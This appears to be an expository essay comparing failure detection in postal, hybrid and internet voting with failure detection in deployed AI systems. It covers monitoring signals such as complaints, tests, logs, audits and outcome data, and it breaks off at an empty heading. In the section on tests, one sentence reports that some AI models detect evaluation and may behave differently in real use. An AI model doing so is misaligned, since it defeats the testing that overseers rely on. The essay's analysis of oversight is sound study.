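# Does automating a process make its failures invisible and widespread? The remote-voting argument and the detection of failures in deployed AI systems

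## What automation and dematerialisation change, and what it means to detect a failure

Automation means handing a step that people performed or checked to a machine. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and election authorities have done it for decades, mostly to save time and avoid human error. It also changes how a process fails and who can detect the failure. Researchers have debated this at length about voting. An election has to convince the losers, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can check the machine's record by asking voters afterwards how they voted. The argument now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems are taking over steps where a person used to look at the case, such as reading a scan or answering a customer's complaint.

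### The same ballot, counted two ways

Article L. 65 of the French electoral code, which appears in the Préfecture de la Loire's extract *dispositions sur le secret et la liberte du vote*, sets the rules for counting ballots in a polling station. When voting closes, officials count the signatures in the register. They then open the box, check the number of envelopes against the signatures, and must record any difference in the minutes. From the voters present, they pick counters, who need only be able to read and write. The counters take out each ballot, read it and tally it in front of anyone who wants to stay.

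A voting computer holds votes only as data, so there are no ballots for anyone to read. *Electronic Voting* (Enguehard and Graton, 2008) describes how voters go to their usual polling station and enter their choices directly on the machine, which gives the totals at the end of the day. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) examined such an election after several constituencies had used computers of this kind to elect the Bundestag. It found that voters and officials can compare the number of votes the machine processed with the number of voters admitted to it, but cannot easily tell whether a programming error or deliberate manipulation has altered the votes themselves.

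When voting moves to software, totals can still be compared, but people no longer read the individual votes. If a vote for one candidate is counted for another, the total number of votes is still right, and only somebody who looks at that vote can catch the mistake.

### Two changes, and either can come alone

A machine took over the counting of that ballot, which is automation. The paper also disappeared, which is dematerialisation, the replacement of a process's physical objects, such as ballots or signed registers, with data.

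Automation and dematerialisation often arrive together, but a process can have one without the other. Some votes are automated but still use paper. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) reports that since the 2006 elections, most American voters had been filling in paper ballots for an optical scanner to count. *Vulnerability analysis of three remote voting methods* (Enguehard and Lehn, 2009) describes a "hybrid" postal vote at a French research body, where voters blackened boxes on a card and software counted the scanned cards. A club whose members emailed their votes to the secretary, who read every message and kept the tally by hand, would have dematerialised its vote without automating it.

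Automation can remove a human-checked step, meaning a point where a person looks at the case before it goes on. Dematerialisation removes the object that somebody could go back to later. The scanner's operators no longer read the papers themselves, but they can still open the box and do so, though they may never do it. Enguehard and Graton complain that officials treat a paper trail as a safeguard in itself, even when nobody has used it to verify the count.

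### How far a fault reaches, and who can see it

A vulnerability is a way a process could go wrong, and a failure is a case in which it did. If a postal worker could steam open an envelope, the process has a vulnerability, but a failure occurs only if one does. Finding many vulnerabilities does not show how often a process fails. Nor does finding few failures show that few occurred, since others may have gone undetected.

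Enguehard and Lehn rate each vulnerability on magnitude, visibility and difficulty (roughly how hard it is to exploit or how rarely it arises). Magnitude is the number of votes that one fraud or malfunction could affect: a few, enough to change the outcome, or potentially nearly all. Visibility ranges from consequences that nobody can see, through those that people can see but cannot prove to a court, to those clear enough for a court to annul the election. The magnitude and visibility scales also apply to processes other than voting, with "cases" in place of "votes".

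A failure is widespread, as distinct from common, when one cause reaches many cases. *Bits or Paper* (Willemson, 2017) cites a study that put the human error rate in counting paper ballots at roughly 1 to 2%, depending on the method. Errors at that rate turn up in every polling station, but each has its own cause. Suppose 100,000 people choose between two candidates and the counters misread 1% of the ballots, with each error equally likely to help either candidate. About 1,000 ballots go to the wrong pile. Each moves the margin by two votes, but most of these moves cancel out, so the margin is typically wrong by about 2 × √1,000, or 63 votes. If a software fault instead misreads the same 1%, always in favour of the same candidate, the margin is wrong by 2,000 votes. The German Federal Constitutional Court recognised this kind of reach when it observed that an error in voting software can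 affect every device in use, whereas a tampered machine affects only the votes cast on it.

"Correlated" is a statistical term that people often use loosely to mean "widespread". Two failures, A and B, are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so the probability of both is greater than the probability of A times the probability of B. Suppose two reviewers check the same invoices and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they had the same training and overlook the same things, as many as one in ten could get past both, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Correlated failures usually have a shared cause, but one can measure the correlation without knowing the cause. Correlated failures also need not be widespread. Two counters at one table may both misread a ballot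 because it is smudged, but their shared mistake affects only one vote.

Reach and visibility give four combinations. The voting examples here follow cases in Enguehard and Lehn.

| | Everyday example | Example from remote voting |
|---|---|---|
| Local and visible | A cash machine swallows one customer's card | Someone forces a relative to vote a certain way, and the relative knows it |
| Local and invisible | A letter goes missing that the addressee was not expecting | One voter's papers go astray in the post, and the voter never notices |
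| Widespread and visible | Card payments stop working across a country for an afternoon | Attackers flood the voting website with connections, and voters cannot get through |
| Widespread and invisible | A rounding fault in a chain's till software overcharges every customer by a penny | A virus on many voters' computers changes their choices before encryption |

The outages in the table show that a failure can be widespread without being hidden. When a payment system goes down for a whole country, everybody knows within minutes. Scale by itself tends to make a failure easier to detect, because more people are there to notice it. Large failures stay hidden when the output looks normal, as when a till still prints a receipt or a voting site still sends its confirmation.

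### Four stages of detection

The relative in the table knows about the coercion and the election office does not, so whether the failure is visible depends on whose view counts. Detection can be split into four stages. Someone notices that something is wrong, the news reaches a person who can act on it, someone finds the cause, and someone can prove the failure to people who would rather not believe it. At a public hand count, all four can happen at the counting table in a minute or two. A counter objects to a misread ballot, the officials beside them can see the mistake, and the paper ballot proves it. In other settings, one stage can happen without the next.

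Noticing and reporting are the easiest to confuse. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, a study of conversations between people and chatbots, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible when something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it. Some of those users believed a wrong answer, and others presumably saw that it was wrong and closed the window. The definition covers both cases, which is right from the company's point of view because it hears nothing in either. But in the second case the user did notice, and a better way of reporting might have been enough to alert the company.

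A report of a failure also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects comments from workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant was unclear about the plan once somebody had detected an anomaly. Another did not know where to report odd behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, adds that the hazard may remain if the person who receives the warning has no power to intervene.

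Finding the cause can take far longer than noticing the symptom. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists causes that a hospital's safety team might have to distinguish between when a clinical AI system starts to go wrong: the model's performance may have drifted, the patients may no longer resemble the data it was trained on, the interface may encourage misuse, or the staff may be overworked or poorly trained. Engineers would normally try to reproduce the fault, but Rao and colleagues point out that an AI system given the same task twice may produce different results. A successful second run therefore proves little about the first.

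Someone can notice a failure without being able to prove it. If a voting computer prints each vote for the voter to check, a voter who sees the wrong name on the paper can tell an official on the spot. But Enguehard and Graton ask whether anyone will believe the voter, who cannot show which button he or she pressed. Rivest accepts that some misbehaviour of this kind leaves no tangible proof, and for his purposes it is enough that voters can detect and report it. Enguehard and Lehn would put such a fault in the middle of their visibility scale. The stages can also come in a different order. When French officials find more envelopes than signatures, they have proof that something went wrong before anyone has a theory about what.

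### What the operator of an AI system can see

A deployed AI system is a trained model and its surrounding software and data, in at least partial working use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives as typical examples a general-purpose chatbot, a product that takes notes at doctors' appointments, and an algorithm that several banks use to decide on loans. Often one organisation builds the model and another runs the system, and each may have information the other lacks. Broadly, the operator has five kinds of signal for detecting failures.

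Complaints are the most direct way to detect a failure, but they depend entirely on people noticing a problem and reporting it. Staff may react without complaining, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends that hospitals also monitor IT tickets, near-miss reports and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the system. A complaint that may look like bad luck on its own would point to a shared cause if there were fifty like it. For that reason, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collecting reports about a given system in one place, though it found no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use.

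In a test, the operator runs cases where the right answer is already known. Testing can find failures before they harm a user, but only in the cases the testers thought of. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. Rivest had a similar worry about testing voting computers on election day, because an accomplice could signal to malicious code whether it was in a test or a real vote.

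Logs record what the system did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says they can show whether the system is staying within approved bounds and, after an alleged failure, establish what the system was at the time and what had changed. They are therefore most useful for finding the cause of a failure, and less useful for revealing that one has occurred. According to Potts and Sudhof, product teams generally watch completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and a fluent wrong answer can do well on all of them. Privacy also limits the use of logs, because they may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share. Enguehard and Lehn found a harder version of this problem in internet voting, where a complete log would reveal how everybody had voted.

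In an audit, someone, ideally independent of the operator, checks the system or its records against a standard. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adapts NIST's six categories of monitoring for this purpose. They cover whether the system still performs as intended, its infrastructure, its security, how people act on its output, its legal compliance and its wider effects on society. An auditor who examines only one of these may miss failures in the others.

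Outcome data record what turned out to be true, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient had the disease. They come from outside the system, so the system cannot easily distort them, but they can take months or years to arrive, and some never do. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Three positions

The disagreement about automation is largely about which failures it removes and which it introduces. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) describes both kinds for elections, where machines eliminate manual counting errors and local fraud, but a single software flaw could silently alter a tally nationwide. Three positions have developed on this trade-off.

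Enguehard and Lehn conclude that automation combined with dematerialisation tends to replace visible, smaller vulnerabilities with invisible, widespread ones, which is the substitution claim.

Defenders of automation, including Willemson on internet voting, reply that it can make failures rarer and easier to find. They also argue that paper systems have comparable weaknesses, which people have had longer to get used to.

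A third view is that detecting a failure depends on whether an independent record survives, meaning evidence of what should have happened that the system under test did not produce and cannot alter. This is close to what Rivest calls software independence, which means that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in an election outcome.

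## The case that automation trades small visible faults for large invisible ones

The substitution claim comes from a comparison of three ways to vote remotely. Enguehard and Lehn, from a computer science laboratory at the University of Nantes, presented the comparison at a political science congress in Santiago in July 2009. *Analyse des vulnérabilités de trois modes de vote à distance* (Enguehard, 2008) had already compared the same systems on the same scales and reached the same conclusion in almost the same words. The two papers amount to one study, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

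### Three systems and nine phases

In the comparison, the postal and internet votes follow the procedures that the canton of Geneva used in 2007. The hybrid vote is the one that the French research organisation CNRS held for its national committee in 2008.

Postal voters in Geneva received a voting card with their name on it, an anonymous envelope and an outer envelope. They put the ballot in the anonymous envelope, then put that envelope and the signed card in the outer one. Election staff ticked the names off the register, took out the anonymous envelopes, mixed them so that nobody could match them to voters, then opened them and counted the votes. The hybrid vote needed only one envelope and one card, which had a barcode or number identifying the voter next to the boxes for the candidates. A single program read the scanned card, marked the register and added up the votes. Internet voters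 got a login and password by post and voted in a browser. Their encrypted votes went to a server, which stored them until voting closed, then decrypted and counted them.

Enguehard and Lehn split all three procedures into the same nine phases. The office prepares the material, packs it and posts it. The voter receives it, makes a choice and prepares the vote for sending. The vote travels back, and the office receives and counts it. This lets them compare the theft of an envelope with the interception of a data packet, since both happen while the vote is on its way.

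On their three-level scales, the worst vulnerability has large magnitude, zero visibility and small difficulty. Medium visibility, where people can see the consequences but cannot prove them to a court, is still a serious problem. Proof matters because a judge, not a computer scientist, can annul an election, as Enguehard (2018) told a French Senate inquiry in *Audition de Chantal Enguehard*.

### The three methods compared

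The table groups the nine phases into six and gives the main vulnerabilities that Enguehard and Lehn describe.

| | Postal | Hybrid | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material goes out | Some voters never get their papers (medium magnitude, medium visibility) | As postal | As postal, and someone could copy the whole list of passwords unseen |
| Voter receives it | Someone in the household takes the envelope (a few votes) | As postal | As postal |
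| Voter chooses | Coercion (a few votes) | As postal | Coercion, and malware that reads or changes votes (many votes, almost invisible) |
| Vote travels back | Envelopes go missing, or someone opens them (medium visibility, rising with the number) | As postal | Attackers destroy votes and send false confirmations, or flood the site so that nobody can vote |
| Office receives it | Staff destroy or replace envelopes (medium visibility) | Staff destroy envelopes, but replacing them is harder because each card is unique | Someone with access to the server alters votes or links them to voters (potentially all votes) |
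| Count | None listed | One program miscounts or discloses every vote unseen | As hybrid, and a program adds votes in the names of abstainers |

The early phases are much the same for everybody, because Geneva's internet voters also received their passwords by post. An insider could leave some voters off the mailing. The letters are not registered, so nobody checks that they arrive, and an inattentive voter may not notice that one is missing. Undelivered envelopes come back to the office, where staff might use them to vote. Enguehard and Lehn want officials to count the returned envelopes and record the number in the minutes.

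The methods differ most once the voter has made a choice. One or two postal votes are easy to steal, but stealing thousands takes many people, and the more people are involved, the more likely somebody is to notice. Enguehard and Lehn therefore conclude that postal voting fraud is possible but cannot go unnoticed on a large scale. They point out that France banned postal voting in political elections in 1975, after many proven cases of fraud.

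A virus on voters' computers breaks that link. Its author can test it beforehand against the antivirus programs voters use. It can then spread quietly, stay dormant until voting day, and change the vote after the voter confirms it but before the computer encrypts it. Encryption doesn't help, because it protects the altered vote on its way to the server.

In late ballot stuffing, a fraudulent program on the server waits until the last minutes of voting, then looks up who has not voted, creates a vote for each of them and ticks their names in the register. The number of votes still matches the number of names ticked, and the late surge doesn't look odd because voting sites are busiest just before they close. To do the same by post, a fraudster would need an envelope and a signed card for every abstainer. Some abstainers may later find that they are recorded as having voted, but they cannot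 prove that they did not. Under the study's definitions, the fraud therefore has medium visibility, so even this example is not the worst case.

### Repeat voting

Coercion is a problem for all remote voting, because no official is in the room. Some internet systems deal with it by letting people vote as often as they like and counting only the last vote. Suppose an employer stands over a worker and makes her vote for his candidate. She can vote again later at home for the candidate she prefers. The employer cannot tell whether she has done so, so he has little reason to coerce her.

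To cancel Tuesday's vote, however, the server has to find it, so it must keep a link between each stored vote and the identifier of the person who cast it. It must do this for all voters, because any of them might vote again. Anyone who obtained and analysed these records could learn how everybody had voted. Enguehard and Lehn conclude that repeat voting removes a small weakness, which is visible at least to the coerced voter, and introduces a large hidden one.

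Whether this is a bad trade depends on numbers that the study does not give. Suppose that coercion would affect 100 voters out of 100,000, and that p is the probability that somebody obtains the files and reads them. The expected number of voters who lose their secrecy is then 100,000 × p, which is more than 100 if p is above one in a thousand. Encryption lowers p, because a thief has to decrypt the votes after obtaining the files. Enguehard and Lehn reply that a malicious person with access to the server, enough data and enough time might still reconstruct the votes. If they are right, p is above zero, but it could still be below one in a thousand.

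The harms also differ in kind, because coercing a voter changes the count and exposing a vote does not, although Enguehard suggests that people who doubt the secrecy of their vote may choose a safer candidate. Coercion may also be invisible to the election office, since the worker knows about it but may be too frightened to tell anyone.

### The argument behind the ratings

Enguehard and Lehn do not set out their reasoning as premises and a conclusion, but it goes roughly like this:

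1. Copying or changing data costs almost nothing, so altering thousands of votes takes little more effort than altering one.
2. All the votes pass through the same few programs, so one person with access can reach every vote.
3. People cannot see or touch data. They can only observe outputs that are supposed to reflect what the system did.
4. Ballot secrecy forbids a complete log linking voters to votes, which is the record that would expose a change.

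**Conclusion:** One person can alter a large share of the votes, and others may be unable to notice it, let alone prove it.

Faults in automated systems are larger because copying is easy and access is central, which also makes secrecy harder to protect in a computer. Mixing paper envelopes permanently separates voters from their votes, but someone may copy a computer file linking them before it is deleted, or recover it afterwards. Electronic shuffling can also fail. CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia.

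Enguehard and Lehn consider several ways for experts to inspect a program whose workings the senses cannot observe, and find limits to each. Testing cannot reproduce a real election with thousands of voters, and a program that passes may still fail later. Formal development methods can prove mathematically that a program is correct, but they are expensive and work only for limited components. Expert reviewers may miss errors, and even if they find none, they cannot be sure that the program running on election day is the one they reviewed. The paper quotes Ken Thompson, a co-designer of the UNIX operating system: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

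Taken literally, Thompson's warning would also rule out computers in banks and aircraft. Voting differs because ballots must be secret. Enguehard illustrates this with an election between two candidates, Ubu and Shadock. If the voting machine logs every vote in order, anyone who knows the order in which people voted can tell who chose whom. If the log leaves out the order, it cannot show whether a vote for Ubu was changed to one for Shadock before it was logged, because each entry can still look consistent from arrival to count.

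Supporters of voting by phone often compare it to online banking, as Nix (2026) does in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack*, written on behalf of the Mobile Voting Project, an American non-profit. Jefferson (2014), in *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can't I Vote Online?*, answers that online banking is not especially safe. Banks and merchants lose billions of dollars a year to fraud and pass the cost on in prices and fees. But they can eventually detect most of it, because both sides of a transaction keep records and can compare them, and they can then reverse the payment. Election officials must not know how anyone voted, so they have no second record to compare. Even if they learn that a particular person voted illegally, they cannot find that person's ballot to remove it. Elections also tolerate less error. Jefferson notes that businesses routinely cope with online losses of more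 than 1%, while margins of less than 0.1% have decided who became a US senator, governor or president.

Jefferson's comparison supports Enguehard and Lehn on voting but limits how far their argument extends. A bank or hospital may lawfully keep a full record of each case. If it does, and somebody compares that record with what happened, easy copying and central access still make faults widespread, but the faults need not be invisible.

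### Hybrid voting and the recount circle

In hybrid voting, the voters' cards still exist after the count. If the software gives some of one candidate's votes to another, people could discover this by counting the cards by hand. Still, Enguehard and Lehn say that the method has large-scale vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit and could stay invisible.

Their reason is partly legal. The total number of votes stays correct, so nothing in the published result looks wrong. A losing candidate who suspects a fault has to ask the election judge for a recount, and the judge will want evidence. But the evidence is in the cards, and only a recount could reveal it. Enguehard explains this more clearly in the French paper, saying that without a recount there is no material evidence to support the suspicions put to the judge.

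They also give a weaker, practical reason. They call a recount of several thousand ballots impossible because somebody must keep the cards under seal, find enough people to count them and justify the effort. But in the postal method, which they rate more favourably, people routinely open the envelopes and count the ballots, so counting several thousand is a nuisance but hardly impossible. A better practical objection is that every card shows both the voter's number and the voter's choice, so the counters in a public recount would see the two together.

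The circle depends on the rules. A law requiring people to count some of the cards after every election would break it, because nobody would need to suspect a fault first. Hybrid voting also complicates the wording of the substitution claim, in which the cause is automation combined with dematerialisation. In hybrid voting the count was automated but the ballots stayed on paper, and Enguehard and Lehn still found large, invisible vulnerabilities. On their analysis, keeping paper ballots does not make a fault visible if nobody is entitled to examine the ballots.

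### How much weight the ratings can bear

The authors rated the vulnerabilities by their own judgement. They call difficulty a "fuzzy estimation", and they do not explain how they chose between levels or ask anyone else to rate them. Some of their ratings also shift. They describe copying the list of passwords as easy and potentially affecting the entire electorate, but then add that many systems also ask for a date or town of birth, and that collecting these for many people may be insurmountable.

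The comparison uses only one system for each method, so a fault in a system can look like a fault in the method. In the CNRS vote, the same software read both the voter's number and the voter's choice, so one insider could expose everyone's vote. A hybrid system with two envelopes and an unmarked ballot might avoid this while still counting votes by scanner.

The comparison is also uneven. Enguehard and Lehn list no vulnerability for the hand count of postal votes, although people misread ballots and make mistakes in addition. They rate visibility only for vulnerabilities of medium or large magnitude, so the "visible, smaller" half of their conclusion rests on a few remarks, such as the one about coercion. In Geneva, internet voting kept the risks of posting the material and of coercion at home, removed the risk of losing a completed ballot in the post, and added risks at the voter's computer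 and the server. It also added the risk of flooding the website, a failure that is widespread and immediately visible. "Tends to substitute" is therefore a fair summary of the later phases but not of the whole process.

Most importantly, the study does not measure how often anybody stole postal votes or altered internet votes in Geneva. The French ban of 1975 shows that some postal fraud came to light, but not how much remained hidden. The study's claim that large postal fraud cannot go unnoticed is plausible because such fraud needs so many accomplices, but it is still an inference from how the process works.

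Enguehard's later version of the argument relies less on guesses about likelihood. In her Senate testimony, she treats security and transparency as independent properties. She classifies voting in French polling stations with see-through ballot boxes as insecure but transparent. Cheating is possible there, but the more votes it affects, the more likely observers are to see it and give a judge something to act on. A vote can also be secure but opaque. Its result may be correct, but nobody can demonstrate this to the losers, who may protest in the streets if the result is close. She concludes that better security cannot make up for lost transparency.

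This is a stronger argument because it would still hold if electronic fraud were found to be rare. But it is mainly about whether people can check a result, and it gives little evidence of how many results are wrong. To show that a hidden change could matter, Enguehard cites her earlier work on two-candidate contests in four French legislative elections. Diverting 5% of the votes to one candidate would have changed the winner in a quarter of those contests, and she thinks such a small shift would be unlikely to attract attention.

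### The claim in 2026

Election security specialists still have this concern. In January 2026, 21 computer scientists signed *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Their main claim is that a single attacker, anywhere in the world, could alter a very large number of ballots at once, possibly without detection. They say this could happen on the voter's phone or computer, on the server, or at the county election office. They add that systems that let voters verify their ballots do not solve the problem.

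The election office is on the list because some systems print the votes there after receiving them over the internet. Nix presents these paper copies as a safeguard, but the office can print only what it received, and malware on its computers might change even that. If a voter's phone sent the wrong choice, the paper shows the wrong choice, and the voter is not there to check it.

The signatories contrast this with large-scale absentee ballot fraud, which they say people occasionally attempt but are typically caught and convicted for. This is the part of the substitution claim that concerns paper, but nobody can count the frauds that went undetected. The argument that paper fraud needs more people and more physical work is better support than the record of convictions.

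The statement is also not entirely independent of the earlier study. One signatory, Andrew Appel, criticized a French internet vote in 2006, and Enguehard and Lehn quote that criticism at the end of their paper. Still, the statement shows that experts who have followed internet voting for decades do not think newer technology has removed the problem. Unlike the study, it makes no general claim about automation. The signatories object to sending votes over the internet, which they compare with a well-run election using paper ballots, whether counted by hand or by machine.

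### Software monoculture

The reasoning about magnitude applies beyond elections. A fault can reach many cases because they all pass through one central system, or because many separate systems run the same software. Internet voting is vulnerable in both ways, since all votes go to one server and many voters have similar computers.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against the second arrangement, which it called a software monoculture. Its seven authors were all computer security specialists, and its publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The report started from the premise that almost everyone used Windows, which by one estimate made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

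If nearly all computers run the same operating system, a flaw in one is a flaw in nearly all of them. A worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, can take over one computer and use it to attack the next, which probably has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues call the result a cascade failure. Organisations usually protect themselves against breakdowns by keeping spare machines. This works well when machines fail at random, but not in a cascade, because the spares have the same flaw and the worm can reach them too. Only different software limits the damage, just as a farmer who grows several crops does not lose all of them to one disease. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

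Repairing the flaws did not seem to be enough. When the Slammer worm struck, a fix for the flaw it used had been available for six months. Many ordinary users did not know how to install such fixes, and operators of critical systems were reluctant to, in case the fix broke something else. Geer and colleagues also suggested that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. They derived this from the amount of code, assuming that complexity grows with its square, and did not count flaws. But the case for diversity does not depend on that estimate, because any flaw in a program does more damage if everybody runs it.

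Diversity is expensive, though. In *Monoculture*, a short exchange (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith points out that companies standardise their computers to save on purchasing and maintenance, and that with a mix of systems they would have to develop their own applications separately for each. An airline does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Geer replies in effect that uniformity is expensive too, but that companies overlook the expense because it takes the form of their system administrators' working hours.

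The monoculture argument supports only half of the substitution claim. It explains why faults in shared software become widespread, but the worms of 2003 were conspicuous. One security firm put the damage from a single worm, SoBig, at nearly $30 billion. Geer suggests that constant amateur attacks could hide professional attackers, who would wait for a worm to leave machines open and then exploit them quietly. Such attacks would be both widespread and hidden, but he describes no actual case.

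## The case that automation makes failures rarer and easier to find

Enguehard and Lehn found many ways for internet voting to go wrong and listed none for the hand count of postal votes. Willemson objects to comparisons like this, which set one system's strengths against another's weaknesses. He is not a neutral judge. He works for Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, has co-written papers on how Estonian voters can check their internet votes, and wrote *Bits or Paper* partly to answer a critical report on Estonia's system. But many of his points are about paper voting, and readers can check them against their own polling station.

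### What a voter can check

Paper ballots are less secret than they look. Sheets of paper differ slightly in colour and surface texture, so somebody with a desktop scanner and the right software could record the blank ballots and recognise them after the vote. British ballots carry serial numbers, which officials could use to find out how people voted. International election observers have criticised the numbers several times for this reason, but the practice dates from 1872 and the public trusts it. Willemson concludes that people's trust in paper comes more from long experience than from analysis of the risks.

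A voter also cannot confirm that the officials counted her ballot. A seal on the box doesn't prove that it stayed closed, because anyone who could seal it once could do it again. She would have to stand next to the box from the moment she voted until the count. Melanie Volkamer, a professor in Darmstadt, told Willemson that she does this, arriving five minutes before the polls close. Even then, a voter cannot watch every official at once, and one of them might put some ballots aside. The box would then hold fewer ballots than the officials had handed out, but that wouldn't prove wrongdoing, because voters may legally take a ballot and not cast it. She could mark her ballot to recognise it, but a vote buyer could use the same mark to check that she had voted as agreed.

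The strength of this argument depends on the local rules. In France, officials would notice a missing envelope when they compared envelopes with signatures. Observers can also deter cheating without being certain about any particular ballot.

After voting on a computer, Estonian internet voters can download the vote to a phone and see whether it arrived as they intended, a check that paper voters lack. This would expose the vote-changing virus that Enguehard and Lehn feared, even if few people used it. If 1% of voters check and a virus alters 1,000 votes, the chance that none of the affected voters checks is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation assumes that the virus cannot predict who will check and has not also infected the phones. Critics of the Estonian system have described a way to infect both devices when the user connects them. A voter who sees the wrong name must also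 convince someone else that the vote was changed.

### One point to guard

Willemson concedes that digital attacks scale better than physical ones, and that internet voting concentrates trust in a few servers and their administrators. But scale helps less with coercing voters, because someone who steals a list of how 10,000 people voted still has to threaten them one by one. This weakens Enguehard and Lehn's objection to repeat voting, since a large loss of secrecy need not lead to widespread coercion.

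He also argues that a single point of failure is easier to guard. A country can run thorough background checks on a few administrators, but not on the tens of thousands of people who may count paper ballots in a large election. An attacker would have to bribe only some of those counters to change the result, and nobody can check every group that might collude.

Better guarding makes an attack less likely but does not limit the damage from one that succeeds. Background checks also do not prevent honest programming mistakes. Willemson himself says that concentration raises the stakes, and that it makes a system easier to secure only "if done properly".

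### How often people miscount

Willemson's figure of roughly 1 to 2% for human counting errors comes from *Post-Election Auditing Effects of Procedure and Ballot Type on Manual Counting Accuracy* (Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert, 2012), in which groups of people counted 120 ballots in a simulated audit. On average, the groups' totals for each candidate were wrong by 1.4%, and 46.7% of the groups got at least one of the four candidates' totals wrong.

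The counting method made a large difference, according to Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012). In one procedure, one person read each ballot aloud, a second checked the reading and two more tallied the votes. Their error rate was between 0.5 and 1%, below Willemson's range. In the other, three people sorted the ballots into piles without dividing up the work, and the error rate reached 2%.

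Real elections give a better comparison between people and machines. In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues compared original counts in Wisconsin with later recounts, which they took to be correct. In a 2011 election where officials recounted everything by hand, the original error rate was 0.276% for hand-counted ballots and 0.152% for scanned ballots. An earlier study of New Hampshire had found rates of 1.98% and 0.95%. The rates differ greatly between the states, but in both, the error rate for scanners was about half the rate for hand counts. The pattern held in 2016 in the Wisconsin counties that recounted by hand, but it reversed in the other counties, where the records do not always show how each place did its recount.

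Most of the errors in Wisconsin's 2016 presidential count cancelled out. Adding gains and losses together gives a difference of 17,681 votes, or 0.59%, between the original count and the recount. Subtracting losses from gains leaves 397 votes, or 0.013%. Ansolabehere and colleagues still want errors minimised, because the public needs to see that officials have managed the election competently.

These results support using scanners for the first count, but they do not show that hand checks are useless. Verified Voting's *Hand Counts Realities Risks* (2023) distinguishes hand counts on election night from those in audits and recounts. A recount is slower, usually covers one contest, and takes place in front of observers. Ansolabehere and colleagues say that the scanners' accuracy is no reason to stop checking them. The 2016 recount found that some scanners had failed to read some ballots because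 voters had used the wrong kind of pen.

### Large and hidden failures on paper

Manual processes can also fail on a large scale. In Wisconsin's 2011 election, a data entry mistake left the city of Brookfield out of the first results. The correction gave one candidate about 7,500 more votes, more than the final statewide margin of 7,004. In the 2012 Iowa Republican caucuses, the party announced that Mitt Romney had won by 8 votes, but Inside Science reports that a recount 16 days later put Rick Santorum ahead by 34.

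Officials caught those mistakes, but Willemson describes one they could easily have missed. In one district in the 2011 Canadian election, officials credited more than 100 votes to the wrong party, and correcting this changed the winner. The law required a recount only if the margin was below one thousandth of the votes, which was 47 votes in that district. If nobody had spotted the mistake, there would have been no automatic recount and the wrong candidate might have taken the seat. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes have gone unnoticed.

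The best-known large failure of paper voting was the "butterfly ballot" used in Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. The county's election supervisor spread the candidates' names over two facing pages, reportedly to make the type larger, and voters punched a hole in a single column between the pages. George W. Bush was first on the left-hand page and had the first hole. Al Gore was second on the left, but the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan, who was first on the right. According to *The Butterfly Did It*, by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, the ballot led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to vote for Buchanan by mistake. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

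The county's absentee voters had used a ballot with a different layout, so the researchers could compare the two. Buchanan's share of the vote was four times as large on election-day ballots as on absentee ballots, and no other county in Florida showed a significant difference between the two. His extra votes also came largely from people who had chosen the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Wand and colleagues served as unpaid expert witnesses in one of the voters' lawsuits, but the absentee comparison is hard to explain by anything other than the ballot layout.

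The butterfly ballot is good evidence that a single fault on paper can affect a whole county, but the fault was visible. Thousands of voters complained, starting on election day, and researchers posted their analyses within days. However, the voters could not get a remedy. The Supreme Court of Florida ruled that the ballot was legal, so no court heard evidence about its effects. A recount would not have helped either, since the ballots correctly recorded the holes people had punched.

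Postal fraud can be large enough to change a result too. In 2018 the Republican candidate Mark Harris led by 905 votes in North Carolina's ninth congressional district. In Bladen County he had won 61% of the postal vote, although registered Republicans had returned only 19% of the postal ballots. Voters said strangers had collected ballots from their homes, which state law forbids, and the state board of elections refused to certify the result. At a hearing in February 2019, a woman testified that she had collected ballots for an operative working for Harris's campaign and filled in some contests that voters left blank. The board ordered a new election. Prosecutors also charged the operative over ballots in the 2016 election, but he died before trial.

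This case partly supports Enguehard and Lehn, who said that large postal fraud needs accomplices and is therefore likely to be discovered. But if the charges over 2016 were right, the operative had already committed fraud in one election without being stopped, and that result stood. Automation also helped to expose the fraud, because the suspicious figures came from the state's electronic records of postal ballots.

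### Asking an algorithm what it would have done

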